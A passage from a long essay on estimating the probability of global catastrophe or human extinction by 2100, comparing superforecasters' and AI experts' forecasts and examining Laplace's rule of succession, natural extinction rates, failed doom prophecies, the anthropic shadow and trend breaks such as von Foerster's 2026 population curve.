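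Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and both did far better than educated members of the public. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found surprisingly few studies that make this comparison, and the best of them, on questions about health, also showed the two performing similarly. According to the review, it is a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Neither side therefore has a general record of greater accuracy that would justify preferring it.

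Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing whose forecast to use. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Yet it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and individuals did not beat even a rule that predicted no change. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that predicts no change will likewise look very accurate in every year before a catastrophe.

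The most important result here is that accurate short-range forecasters did not hold similar views about the year 2100. If they had, everyone else would have had a good reason to move towards those views. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero. With about 170 participants, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by up to 0.15 in either direction, so a weak connection may exist. But this evidence does not show that good forecasters are either more or less worried than the others.

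### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament's figures predate most of the AI progress that surprised its participants. The institute now collects newer figures through a regular survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduce in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its organisers selected 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, and also question superforecasters and members of the public.

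The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe in the sense used here. It asked for estimates under two assumptions. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

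| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The long-range estimates are five times as high if progress is rapid, and the 2030 estimate is more than twelve times as high. Under rapid progress, the experts gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. AI's share was about 30% under slow progress.

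Getting a single estimate from the table requires choosing a probability of rapid progress. If that probability is 20% and progress is otherwise assumed to be slow, the estimate for 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If it is 50%, the estimate is 6%. Including intermediate rates of progress would raise both estimates slightly. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities do.

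The institute's written summary gives medians for catastrophe only for the experts, so we can't tell from the 2% and 10% what superforecasters now believe. It also gives each group's median probability of a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In 2022 superforecasters gave low estimates of the probability of extinction, but evidently not because they thought AI was harmless.

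### From underestimated progress to underestimated risk

The superforecasters underestimated AI, which may be a reason to raise their estimate of extinction. To see how large that correction could be, we can again assume that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. The estimate is then the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by then.

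The surprises of 2022 to 2025 bear mainly on the first factor, which can't exceed 1. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume AGI by 2070, which multiplies the odds by 4.5. The same factor would raise the full group's estimate from 0.38% to 1.7%. So even if the superforecasters had been certain that AGI was coming, their estimate would have stayed below the AI experts' 3%, and far below the 30% that someone very worried might give.

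The remaining disagreement is about the second factor. According to Hadshar's summary, the tournament's teams justified a low figure by arguing that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that they wouldn't give AI control of critical systems in the first place. A model's score in mathematics has little direct bearing on any of these reasons.

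One weakness of this calculation is that it treats AGI in 2030 the same as AGI in 2069, since both count as "by 2070". The earlier date would leave more years for things to go wrong before 2100 and fewer in which to prepare. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 rose only fivefold between the slow and rapid cases, which is close to the factor of 4.5 from the older survey of different people on a different question.

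A better argument for the correction is that one habit of mind may have caused both errors. People who expect the world to change slowly will give low probabilities to a gold medal for AI in 2025 and to extinction in 2080. Since this habit failed on AI, one should trust it less on AI risk. But it helped with the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture. If it caused both errors, one might also expect the participants who were least accurate on the short-range questions to give the lowest estimates of risk, and they didn't. That test is weak, since the accuracy scores cover all 38 questions and not just those on AI.

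The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which panelists forecast when AGI will arrive and revisited a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Because forecasters can update, a correction for excessive caution about progress that fits the 2022 figures may be too large for later forecasts. Doubling the odds seems reasonable for the 2022 figures, which takes 0.38% to about 0.8%. Raising the odds by more than a factor of 5 needs an argument about the danger itself.

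### Experts who chose their danger

The opposite worry is that experts give high figures because people who already feared the danger were more likely to study it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer scientists are worried about AI. If half of the worried ones go into research on its risks, and one in twenty of the others do, the new field has 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. More than half of its members are worried before they do any research, compared with a tenth of the profession.

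The tournament shows signs of this. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another commenter suggested that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is an odd choice for an academic but a natural one for someone who forecasts as a hobby. The experts who stayed may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

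*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. The arguments may convince people who learn them, or only people who are already worried may bother to learn them. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these explanations. The adversarial collaboration is weak evidence against the first, since its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and barely changed their minds. However, they had already heard the case and rejected it, so the arguments might still convince newcomers.

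A better check is to compare experts whom organisers recruited in different ways. In 2022 the tournament's 30 or so AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The much larger panel of 2026 gives 10% even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, and 2% if progress is slow. Its overall estimate should lie between those figures, and so below 12%, even though AI advanced faster between 2022 and 2026 than either group in the tournament had expected. It is more likely that the tournament attracted an unusually worried group than that experts in general became calmer over those four years. If the panel's overall estimate is about 4%, selection could have raised the tournament experts' odds by a factor of about 3.

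That would remove much, but not all, of the gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. A selection effect also wouldn't mean that the experts' remaining concern is mistaken, since they may have entered the field because they noticed something others missed.

Superforecasters earned the title on questions that mostly closed within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. Over such periods the usual state of affairs tends to continue, so the contests may select for people who expect it to. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also have records on resolved questions, but they are selected differently. In the figures Hadshar collected, they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%. That is about halfway between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates in percentage points, and nearer to the experts' in log-odds.

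### How large an error to allow for

The tournament also gives a rough idea of the groups' typical error, $s_2$ in the weight formula. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. If the groups are equally reliable, as their short-range records suggest, and make unrelated errors of typical size $s$, the typical gap between them is $s\sqrt{2}$. A gap of 2.1 then implies an $s$ of about 1.5. The midpoint of the two estimates in log-odds is 1.1%, with a typical error of about 1.

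The two groups must share some errors, which the gap between their estimates doesn't reveal. They answered at the same time, knew much the same arguments, and expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same gap implies a typical error of 2.1 for each group and 1.8 for the midpoint. Someone whose own typical error is 2, and unrelated to the groups' errors, would give their own estimate a weight of about 0.2 if the groups' errors were uncorrelated and 0.45 if the correlation were 0.5. An initial estimate of 30% for extinction from AI would then become 2.3% or 5.4%, respectively.

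A single gap is very little data for estimating a typical error, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Both groups' forecasts may be far too high or far too low. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether AGI exists. The superforecasters put that probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

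## Turning past trends into a probability

Extrapolation uses the record of what has happened, rather than the opinions of forecasters and experts, and it takes four steps. First, the person making the estimate names the pattern they expect to continue, such as "no catastrophe has happened". Second, they choose the date from which to start counting and the reference class, which is the set of past cases from which they take a frequency for the new one. Third, they compute what the pattern implies by the end of the period if it continues. Fourth, they ask whether the danger they have in mind belongs to the class at all, because a long record of surviving asteroids is no evidence about a virus that somebody designs next year. Most of the disagreement is about the date and the class, since the computation is easy.

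### Laplace's rule for a record of survival

Counting past occurrences gives a probability of zero for any event that has never happened. There have been no catastrophes in 81 years, but hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem in the eighteenth century by treating the event's probability as unknown. Suppose the event has the same probability $p$ every year and that, before looking at the record, we consider all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. This second assumption is called the *uniform prior*.

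If the yearly probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this chance, and rescaling the result so that it totals 1 gives a posterior density of $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. High values of $p$ are now much less likely than low ones. To find the chance of a further $m$ years without the event, we average $(1-p)^m$ over that posterior:

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n}(1-p)^{m}\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

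The chance of at least one event in the next $m$ years is therefore

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

For the next year alone, this is 1/(*n* + 2). The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* summarises the rule as the expectation that something that has lasted a number of years should last about as many more.

For the period from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, *m* is 74. If we count from the end of 1945, the year of the first nuclear weapons, then *n* is 81 and the rule gives 74/156, or 47%. If we count from the appearance of our species about 300,000 years ago, it gives 74/300,075, or about 0.025%. Both calculations use the same formula and the fact that humanity has survived so far, but the first answer is over 1,900 times the second because the count starts later.

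Only the count from 1945 could apply to catastrophe as well as extinction. We know humanity has survived for the last 300,000 years, but nobody recorded whether a tenth of it ever died within five years. Even for extinction alone, the two starting dates give such different answers because choosing one requires a judgment about when the danger began. Starting in 1945 means treating earlier years as irrelevant, while starting with the first humans means assuming that the present is no more dangerous than the Stone Age.

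*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the observation period when the event became significantly more likely. That would be 2003 for the collapse of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper completed that year, and 1949 for a nuclear war between two countries, when a second country had the bomb. Where no date stands out, the post suggests averaging the estimates from several dates. This helps less than one might hope, because the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the most recent date gets. For example, the equally weighted average of 47% and 0.025% is about 24%, or half the larger figure.

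### What the uniform prior assumes

The later the starting date, the more the answer depends on the prior. With no record, the rule gives the event a 50% chance in the first year and a 98.7% chance within 74 years. Someone who applied it at the end of 1945 would have given humanity 1 chance in 82 of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe. After 81 years without one, the estimate for the next 74 years has fallen from 98.7% to 47%, but few people who quote such a figure would have accepted the initial estimate.

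A commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that a uniform prior treats the probability scale as special. A prior that is flat in probabilities isn't flat in odds or log-odds. A uniform prior on the yearly probability of a global catastrophe puts 99% of its weight on risks above 1%, which is a strong assumption.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes replacing the 50% with something more reasonable, taken from related cases. For nuclear war, one could look at how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war with each other. If the chance in the first year is 1/*M*, the same derivation with a different prior gives

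$$P = \frac{m}{n+M+m-1},$$

which is Laplace's rule when *M* is 2. The table shows what 81 safe years do to the risk over a period of 74 years.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Risk over 74 years, with no record | Risk over 74 years, after 81 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 50 | 60% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73% | 0.73% |

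Survival since 1945 is good evidence against a yearly risk of several per cent. Someone who already thought the yearly risk was about 1 in 1,000 would have expected to survive this long, so they learn almost nothing from it.

The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time, though this matters less. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gives 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit, which gives a probability of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that the event will happen in the next *t* years after *T* years without it. With *T* = 81 and *t* = 74, the probability is 48%, almost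 the same as under Laplace's rule. They warn that their version, like Laplace's, overstates the risk when the record is short and people have good reason to expect a long wait.

The estimate can depend as much on what is counted as on when the count starts. *A toy model for technological existential risk* uses Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn blindly from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that causes human extinction. Nobody has drawn one yet. If humanity has drawn one ball a year since agriculture began about 10,000 years ago, Laplace's rule gives a 1% chance of a black ball in the next century. If nearly all the drawing took place in the last 250 years, the chance is 28%. If each year of one person's life counts as a draw, it is 62%, because so many people will be alive in the coming century. If each billion dollars of economic output counts as a draw, it is 90%.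 The post concludes only that past safety can't make us very confident about future technology when most of the technology is still to come, and it doesn't present these figures as literal estimates.

A commenter on the post objected that the urn may contain no black balls, a possibility to which Laplace's prior gives no weight. Suppose someone gives it a 50% chance and otherwise keeps the uniform prior. If the urn does contain black balls, the chance of 250 safe draws in a row is 1 in 251. After such a record, the probability that the urn contains any black balls falls from 50% to 1/252, and the risk over the next hundred draws is 0.11%, compared with 28% under Laplace's prior.

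All these versions assume that the danger is about the same in each year or each draw. A reader commenting on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a situation does, from a *step risk*, which comes with a particular transition. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, since someone might use them in any year they exist. The reader classes AI as a step risk. If most of the danger comes when AI systems first surpass people, surviving the years before that is not evidence that the danger is low. A person whose 30% estimate comes half from nuclear war and half from AI should therefore use the record since 1945 to lower only the nuclear half.

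### The natural rate of extinction

Long records are most useful for natural dangers, because these have threatened people throughout their existence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on the extinction rate from the fact that anatomically modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a find in Morocco may be 315,000. If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is $e^{-\mu t}$. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and if we count its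 whole history as our own, the one-in-ten bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

Over the 74 years to 2100, these bounds come to 0.53%, 0.085% and 0.0085%, which are upper limits rather than estimates. The method doesn't require a list of hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the result against other evidence. The highest rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. The typical species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are the awkward case, because by one estimate an eruption of a thousand cubic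 kilometres happens every 17,000 years, close to the loosest bound. But people in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, so most such eruptions probably don't threaten the species.

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist for 99.9% of the period the record covers, so it can't limit estimates of their risk. Natural disease is an intermediate case because it is an old danger that modern travel could spread everywhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest asking how much modern conditions must have raised the risk for a given estimate to be right. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the loosest bound, or by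 at least 870 under the tightest.

They think people are now probably a greater danger to themselves than nature is. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was still more than four times the loosest upper bound on the yearly natural risk. This rough illustration rests on one man's guess, but it shows that even a small risk from human activity can be much larger than the natural one.

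Someone revising a 30% estimate can therefore assign almost none of it to natural extinction. They can't do the same for natural catastrophes short of extinction, because humanity's 200,000-year survival record is compatible with disasters that killed a tenth of the population. The record also provides no evidence about human-made risks, which account for nearly all of most people's estimates.

### Failed predictions of doom

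There is also a record of repeated warnings that new technology would ruin the world, and the world is still here. algon33's *The doomers were right* lists the usual examples, from Socrates' worry that books would weaken memory to fears of coffee shops, textile machines and television. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI with the old fears of coffee. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of such predictions and the similar ways they spread suggest a common pattern that has little to do with how plausible each one is, but that each should still be judged on its own reasoning.

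To see how much such a record proves, compare two hypotheses. On one, each alarm carried a 10% risk of disaster. On the other, each carried 1%. If ten alarms pass harmlessly, the Bayes factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\right)^{10} = 0.386,$$

so the odds of 10% against 1% fall by a factor of about 2.6. Someone who began with the two equally likely would now give the 10% hypothesis a probability of 28%. Their estimate for the eleventh alarm would go from 5.5% to 3.5%.

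This is a real change, but a small one considering how often people cite the argument as decisive. Ten harmless alarms do refute the idea that such alarms are right half the time, since the same calculation for 50% against 1% gives a factor of over 900. They can't do much to separate a 10% risk from a 1% risk, because on either hypothesis a run of ten safe outcomes is unsurprising. (At 10% it happens 35% of the time.)

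The factor of 2.6 applies to the odds between two views of alarms in general, so dividing the odds of catastrophe by 2.6 would be a mistake. In the example, the odds of disaster from the eleventh alarm fall by a factor of only 1.6. A person at 30% who thinks their own argument deserves the same discount would go to 21%. In a published estimate, one author applied a milder discount for the argument from failed predictions, multiplying the odds by 0.75, which would take the same person to 24%.

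With a hundred independent alarms instead of ten, the odds of 10% against 1% would fall by a factor of nearly 14,000, so the result depends heavily on which alarms belong in the class.

Those who favour the wide class include every prophecy of doom, religious or technological. Their best reason is that people who believe a false alarm can't tell that it is false, so someone who feels that this alarm is different may be making the same mistake as earlier alarmists. But many predictions on the usual list aren't relevant. People feared that coffee shops would upset the social order, which would not have killed a tenth of humanity, so the failure of that prediction is not evidence of how often warnings of mass death come true. Other predictions were right, since machines did put many textile workers out of work. The wide class is evidence that novelty easily frightens people, which anyone assessing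 the eleventh alarm should bear in mind, but it contains far fewer than a hundred comparable cases.

The narrow class contains only warnings by leading scientists that their own field might destroy humanity, which excludes end-times preachers. On this view, the only clear precedent for AI is nuclear weapons. One could add particle colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes how researchers and laboratory administrators took seriously the possibility that a collider might create a small black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two harmless alarms reduce the odds of 10% against 1% by a factor of only 1.2. Even that factor is too large, because the nuclear danger hasn't passed, and the estimate from Laplace's rule already uses the 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so treating the nuclear warning as a failed prediction would count those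 years twice.

The narrow class also has a weakness, because it includes warnings based on who gives them. The standing of the people worried about AI is a reason to move towards their opinion, but someone who has already done so in the modesty step shouldn't count it again here to set aside the record of false alarms. Standing also doesn't guarantee a fair balance of arguments. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, observes that a small, able community has spent years building the case for danger from AI, while nobody has put comparable effort into the case against. A newcomer therefore hears polished arguments for danger and improvised ones against it, as in a debate with a professional religious apologist. Sempere still puts the probability of doom at around 10%, so this imbalance is a reason to give the warnings less weight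 without dismissing them.

Both classes need a fair count, which lists of failed prophecies rarely provide. People who set out to collect failures will find them, and when a warning comes true, we tend to forget that anyone gave it. A warning that leads to precautions that prevent a disaster is also counted as a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

A person who can't settle on a class can average the probabilities that each one gives. If the probability is 1% under the wide class and stays at 10% under the narrow one, equal weights give 5.5%. A better method, where the information exists, is to look for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time, such as a mechanism that outsiders could check, and see whether the new warning has them. The features have to come from past cases, because otherwise it's too easy to choose ones that the favoured warning happens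 to have.

### Whether survivors can learn from survival

No list compiled by living people could include a correct prediction of human extinction. Some writers conclude that we can learn nothing about the risk from our survival, since anyone looking back would see that humanity had survived, however dangerous the past had been. Ćirković and colleagues call the part of history that nobody could live to observe the *anthropic shadow*.

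They explain it with a model of one period, say a million years. A huge eruption happens in that period with probability *P*, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q*. Given that people are alive to ask, the probability that an eruption happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors will therefore usually find few eruptions in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true chance is 5.5 times the chance inferred from history. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they say that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

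If they are right, the survival record can't lower an estimate of the probability of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds against this worry and found that it mostly makes little difference. Suppose humans could only start to study their own past after some development, such as language, which comes by chance. If the extinction rate were very high, the few populations that reached that point would have done so quickly, and would have a short history. In one of their examples, extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the development takes a million years on average. The populations that survive to reach it are then typically only about 1,000 years old. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, correcting for this effect loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow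 the development is.

The correction becomes large only if the development needs a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, so that nobody could have reached it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible and point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, long before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed at all. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter that we could not have had different evidence. Suppose the record covers *n* periods, with *k* eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of such a record is

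$$\binom{n}{k}(PQ)^k(1-P)^{n-k}.$$

The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on *P*, so it cancels when we compare values of *P*. The remaining formula is the one for an ordinary coin that lands heads *k* times in *n* tosses, and the best-supported value of *P* is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*. With one eruption in eleven periods, the record is about 72 times as likely if *P* is 1/11 as it is if *P* is 1/2.

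The 5.5 comes from treating *P* as known. If we already knew that *P* was 1/2, and that humanity had survived, we should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. It doesn't follow that if we find eruptions in 1 period out of 11, *P* is probably 1/2. A long survival would be very unlikely if *P* were 1/2, so it is strong evidence against that value even before we examine the geological record. Thomas describes this inference as neglecting a base rate, as a doctor would by interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

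The usual comparison is with a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and is impressed that none of them has died of a heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. But if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a lot. To decide which case resembles ours, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the history of Earth. Her existence doesn't depend on what happens here, so she can plainly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and not Jill, and it is hard to see how that could give him any evidence about volcanoes.

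This is convincing, although it relies on a view about how people should reason when they don't know which observer they are, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute that view. Alexey Turchin defends the shadow. He suggests that we may live in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and small human actions could set it off, though he doesn't think the shadow makes natural disasters much more likely. If Thomas is right, our survival is evidence against our living in such a world, just as it is evidence against frequent eruptions, except where the trigger is something people have never done before.

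Whether survival counts as evidence about the risk makes only a modest difference to an estimate based on the record since 1945. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a yearly extinction risk of 1% and one of 0.1%, both constant since 1945. Over the 74 years to 2100, these rates imply a 52% and a 7% chance of extinction, so their estimate is 30%. The chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 was 44% at the higher rate and 92% at the lower. On Thomas's view, survival is evidence against the higher rate, with a Bayes factor of 0.48, and the estimate falls to 22%. If survival is not evidence either way, the estimate stays at 30%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' calculations concern a much longer record, but a partial correction of the kind they allow for would leave this estimate between 22% and 30%. The disagreement has a large effect only for the long record, where it decides whether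 200,000 years of survival rule out a natural extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year.

Someone estimating the probability of catastrophe can mostly ignore the anthropic shadow. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the largest possible distortion is a factor of 1/*Q*, where *Q* is humanity's chance of surviving the event. That factor is 10 if the chance is 10%, but only 1.01 if it is 99%. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would leave the rest to record it, so even people who accept the shadow should let 81 years without such a disaster lower a 30% estimate to about 22%, if they divided their credence over the yearly risk of catastrophe in the same way.

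Near misses are useful for the same reason. A nuclear crisis that ends peacefully leaves its witnesses alive, so the number of crises in the record is close to the number that happened. If twenty crises had each had a 50% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about one in a million. If each had a 5% chance, it would have been 36%. A long list of near misses with no catastrophe is therefore evidence that crises are common, but also that most of them were less likely to end in catastrophe than they seemed. Someone who believes that any nuclear war would have killed everyone, and that our survival is not evidence about the risk, can't draw the second conclusion, but they can still study how each crisis ended and how much depended on luck.

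### When every future is unprecedented

People often shorten the argument from history to the claim that a global catastrophe must be very unlikely because it would be unprecedented. This would be a good argument if the alternatives to catastrophe were familiar.

But the alternatives are also unfamiliar. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that, given the discoveries of the last two centuries, "the world has never changed as fast". If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it will be more than four times its present size by 2100 and about 380 times in three centuries, growth that no civilisation has ever experienced. If growth stops for good, a pattern that has lasted since the Industrial Revolution will end. It would also be new for machines to do most of the thinking, or for every country to agree never to build such machines.

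A property shared by all possible futures is not evidence for any one of them. A catastrophe would certainly be unprecedented. If a century without one has an 80% chance of being unprecedented in some comparable way, then learning that the coming century will be unlike any other gives a Bayes factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, in favour of catastrophe. That would raise a 30% estimate to 35%. The 80% is a guess, but no value could make the factor less than 1, because a catastrophe of this size can't happen in an ordinary century.

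A past trend is better evidence about the future when its cause is still operating. Large asteroids are no more common than they were 100,000 years ago, so their past rarity is a good reason to expect few of them in this century. The fact that nobody has died from a new technology is a much weaker reason for confidence, especially if nobody has built it yet. Without a continuing cause or a comparable record, the fact that a catastrophe has never happened before gives someone who puts its probability at 30% hardly any reason to lower that estimate.

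## How far to trust a trend that has broken before

A trend lasts only as long as its causes do, so a past break in it is evidence that those causes can change. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the pattern an extrapolation relies on, such as a permanent fall in birth rates, rather than one bad year. A trend that has broken before is still worth using, because it held most of the time, but it doesn't justify full confidence. A forecaster can estimate the risk of catastrophe separately for the cases where the trend continues and where it breaks, then average the two risks, weighted by the probability of each case.

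### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and on that date the curve reached infinity. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, they thought that people's ability to communicate and cooperate could make a population grow faster than exponentially. If *N* is the population and *t* the year, they assumed

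$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,N^{1+1/k}.$$

When *k* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so twice as many people grow at twice the rate. The solution is $N = K/(t_0-t)^k$, and the best fit to the 24 estimates was

$$N = \frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}.$$

Each doubling on this curve takes about half of the time left before 2026.87, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, whereas an exponential curve doubles in a fixed time and never reaches infinity. The table compares this curve's mid-year values with United Nations estimates.

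| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | about 1.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | about 1.3% |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 270% | about 0.8% |

The growth rate stopped rising long before the population fell below the curve. Growth peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). By 1975 it had slowed to roughly the rate that the curve required, but the total was still 12% above the curve. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the curve around 1993 according to IBTimes UK, while Willms, in *Doomsday,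 Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The curve and the actual total were then so close that the answer depends on whose population estimates one uses. Anyone who checked only the total would have trusted the trend for thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

The trend broke because birth rates fell. IBTimes UK puts the global birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the older pattern as a loop in which more people produced more technology, and better technology supported more people. The loop broke in the 1960s, when technology kept improving but population growth slowed. Alexander adds that AI might restore it by turning money directly into researchers, so the break may not be permanent.

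Von Foerster gave his date a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years, which covered the scatter of the data around the curve but not the chance that the curve would stop applying. Testing the formula on the past wouldn't have exposed the problem either. According to the paper, Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110.

The curve had to break before 2026, because the Earth can't support 480 billion people. The outcome depended on whether births fell or deaths rose. Von Foerster expected people to be "squeezed to death", but births fell instead, and the break in the trend prevented the disaster he had predicted. A break can make the world safer as easily as more dangerous.

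### Dividing belief between the trend and a break

To decide how much belief a trend deserves, a person needs the length of its record, a count of its past breaks, and an end date. Suppose a pattern has broken twice in 60 years, and the person wants the risk over the next 25. Laplace's rule, extended to a record with *b* breaks in *n* years, gives the yearly chance of another break as

$$q = \frac{b+1}{n+2} = \frac{3}{62} = 4.8\%.$$

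The chance that the pattern lasts all 25 years is $(1-q)^{25}$, or 29%. Suppose also that the person puts the risk of catastrophe over those years at 1% if the pattern holds and 6% if it breaks. Their estimate is then

$$0.29\times 1\% + 0.71\times 6\% = 4.55\%.$$

Ignoring the breaks and extending the trend would have given an estimate of 1%. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the number of breaks.

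| Breaks in 60 years | Yearly chance of another | Chance of lasting 25 years | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 67% | 2.67% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 44% | 3.80% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 29% | 4.55% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 12% | 5.39% |

Counting four past breaks instead of two raises the estimate by less than a percentage point, so whether a dip in some series was a real break matters less than the risk assumed for the case where the pattern breaks. With two breaks, halving that risk from 6% to 3% lowers the estimate to 2.4%, and doubling it to 12% raises the estimate to 8.8%.

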